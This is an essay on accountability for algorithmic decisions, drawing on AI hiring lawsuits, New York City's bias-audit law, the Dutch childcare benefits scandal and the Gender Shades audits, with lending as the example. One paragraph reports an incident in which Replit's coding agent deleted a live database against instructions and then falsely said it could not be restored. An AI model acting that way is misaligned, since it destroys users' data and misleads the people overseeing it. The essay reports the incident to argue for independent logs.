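US courts have yet to settle whether the people affected can also hold a vendor to account directly. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes two cases about hiring software. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can face discrimination claims over its tool. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether scoring job candidates brings a vendor under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which already governs the bank's use of credit reports. If the Eightfold claim succeeds, vendors of other kinds of scores may owe duties to the people scored, even if those people have never heard of the vendor.

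### When software acts on its own

Ownership and logs matter more for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks rather than only producing an output. If a bank classifies risk by consequences, as the OCC suggests, even a simple agent that can start transactions may need close supervision.

An incident in July 2025 shows why the logs can't depend on the agent. Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. He described all this on social media, where he had a large audience, which most refused loan applicants don't have. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised new safeguards, including separating test and live databases.

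If the bank lets an AI agent request documents, update files and send letters, the log should record each action and the permission that allowed it. The person who granted the permission should be answerable for the outcome, since the agent can't pay compensation or be dismissed.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 required publication but left most of the other elements weak. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of it online and notify candidates.

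The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

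Few employers published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posing as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits in the law's first six months.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or has no such tool. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation.

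Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The highest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. A published audit with a low ratio could help somebody bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

The audits that did appear were often uninformative. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 of them in 44 reports, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose another 50 people of unrecorded sex had applied in the example above, and all were women. If none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and their ratio 0.53. If all advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. These assumptions are extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge about their own version of the calculation. Still, a reported 0.8 is much less reassuring when the true ratio could be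 anywhere in that range.

The city's rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, and the law places no duties on the vendors. *Null Compliance* points out that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's system and training data.

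The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was a forum with the power to impose fines, but it hardly used that power. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

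The department relied on complaints, which is a poor way to enforce a duty to notify people. A candidate who receives no notice doesn't know that a tool scored her, so she doesn't know she has a reason to complain. She also can't sue under Local Law 144.

Enforcement may improve. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness because it relies on agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

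A lending regulator could avoid the worst of this by requiring every bank to register its scoring models. Anyone could then recognize a missing entry as a violation, whereas without the requirement its meaning is unclear.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

New York's forum did too little with the information it had. In the Netherlands, several forums examined the same injustice for years before any forced the government to answer for it.

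The Dutch state pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013, the tax administration's benefits office used a model trained on past applications to give each new one a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It also found that staff were not told why the model had flagged an application, so they had to find out what was wrong with it, if anything.

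Parents knew even less. The office demanded documents without making clear what was missing. When some families obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out much of the contents.

Suspicion ruined families mainly because of how the office applied the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If a family received €12,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid the last €300 of its own share, the office would reclaim the entire €12,000. It also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which ruled out a normal repayment plan. The affair affected tens of thousands of families, many with debts of tens of thousands of euros. People lost homes and jobs, marriages broke down, and the authorities took some children into care.

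The model's risk scores were only one reason a family could come under investigation. In the best-known case, the office stopped the allowances of about 300 families in 2014 because it suspected the childminding agency in Eindhoven that they all used. A perfect explanation of the risk scores would not have helped these families, though it might have exposed the use of nationality much earlier and would have given staff a reason to question some scores.

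The families had places to complain from the beginning. The difference between these institutions lay in what each was able and willing to do.

| Institution | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| National Ombudsman | Found in 2017 that the office had treated the Eindhoven families unfairly, and urged compensation | The office did not compensate them; the ombudsman could only recommend |
| Council of State, the highest court for these cases | Accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019 | Parents who appealed kept losing |
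| Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, with a few members of parliament | Uncovered documents and kept asking questions from 2018 | A junior minister resigned in December 2019 |
| Data Protection Authority | Found in 2020 that the office had used nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way | A fine of €2.75 million in 2021 |
| Parliamentary committee | Questioned ministers and officials under oath, and reported in December 2020 | The government resigned in January 2021 |

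Bovens had described this pattern in general terms years earlier. Ombudsmen can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements, but they usually have to leave enforcement to a parliament that can pressure ministers.

Access to records mattered as much as the powers. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the benefits office, wrote a memo saying that the office had wronged the Eindhoven families and should compensate them. The memo reached parliament only in 2020. The ombudsman would have had a much stronger case with access to it in 2017.

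Parents in the affair could appeal to independent judges, but for years the judges accepted the rule that was causing the harm. If the bank's reviewer can only check whether staff applied the 30% cut-off correctly, the bank could follow its procedure and reject every appeal even though its model is wrong about a whole group of applicants. Someone has to review the rejected appeals as a group and have the power to suspend the rule.

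### Why publicity worked on facial analysis companies

Publicity achieved much more, and faster, with software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In the 2018 Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, on photographs of members of parliament. All three did very well on lighter-skinned men. Their error rates on darker-skinned women were close to 35% for IBM, 34.5% for Face++ and 20.8% for Microsoft, according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*.

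Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. Within seven months of the original audit, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates on darker-skinned women of 31.37% and 22.50%, respectively.

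This comparison alone doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos at the start, so they may have been improving too, and the named companies may have already planned their updates. Later results make publicity a more convincing explanation. After the follow-up named Amazon, the company released an update. *Saving Face* (2020), which used a different set of photographs, then found a gap of 0.50 percentage points between Amazon's best and worst results for combinations of gender and skin type. The gap was 19.10 points for Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered.

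Several features of the audit probably helped. Outsiders could buy access to the products and test them without permission. They could check the software's output for each photograph against a correct answer, and the test produced one number per company, which customers could compare. The companies also knew how to reduce the errors, for instance by training on more varied photographs, and the researchers had told them the results before publication.

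Loans have few of these features. A researcher can't send a bank a thousand fictitious applications without risking an accusation of fraud, and nobody can tell from an application whether the person would have repaid. A regulator could supply some of the missing features by running the same test applications through every bank's model and publishing the results by name.

Whoever runs the test would need to vary it, though. *Saving Face* found large gaps on tasks other than guessing gender, and suggests that audits may lead companies to fix only what auditors measure in public. A bank that knows the test applications in advance could likewise fix only how it handles those.

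No one obliged the companies to respond, either. They faced questions, judgement and bad publicity, but Bovens's definition also requires that the actor feel obliged to give an account. A company with no reputation to protect could have ignored all of this, so the bank's applicants need a process that obliges the bank to respond.

### Accountability without explaining the model

These cases support only a narrow version of NIST's claim that accountability presupposes transparency. Moffatt needed a record of what the chatbot had told him, the Gender Shades team needed the software's outputs, and the Dutch parliament needed documents and testimony. In each case, the forum had to find out what the system or the organisation had done, but it could reach a judgement without a description of the model's inner workings. New York's experience counts against the reverse claim, that transparency produces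 accountability, because even the published audits led to no enforcement action that Gerchick and colleagues knew of.

Some people think society should regulate AI through testing, audit and liability, and leave explanation to the engineers. Liability gives the company that understands the system best a reason to find its faults. A law can also spare the injured person from having to explain the technology. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows a court, in some cases, to presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. However, the directive covers harm such as injury and damage to property, so it would not help someone who was refused a loan.

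One of the approach's two weaknesses for loans is that tests of outcomes miss the people the bank refuses, because it never sees whether they would have repaid. The bank could find out by lending to 100 randomly chosen applicants whose scores predict about a 45% chance of default. If the scores are right, about 45 will default and the bank will lose about $150,000, an average of $1,500 per loan. If only 25 default, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the regulator has good evidence, without anyone having looked inside the model, that it is too harsh. The bank would also have made about $50,000, since these loans earn an average of $500 each at a 25% default rate.

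The other weakness is that this applicant's refusal could be wrong even if such a test came out perfectly. Exactly 45 of the 100 might default, yet the two missed payments in her file could belong to somebody else. An audit of average results wouldn't reveal that error, and she can't seek compensation until she knows she has a claim. She needs the reasons for her own refusal, which the law already entitles her to, and a reviewer who can act on what she finds in them.

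The bank also needs to understand its model to obey a judgement against it. A regulator can order the bank to stop refusing creditworthy people who have recently moved house, and can check a year later whether it has stopped. To comply, the bank needs an engineer to work out how the model came to treat a change of address as a sign of default. If nobody can, the bank may have to stop using the model. A regulator prepared to insist on this can hold the bank to account even if neither of them understands the model.
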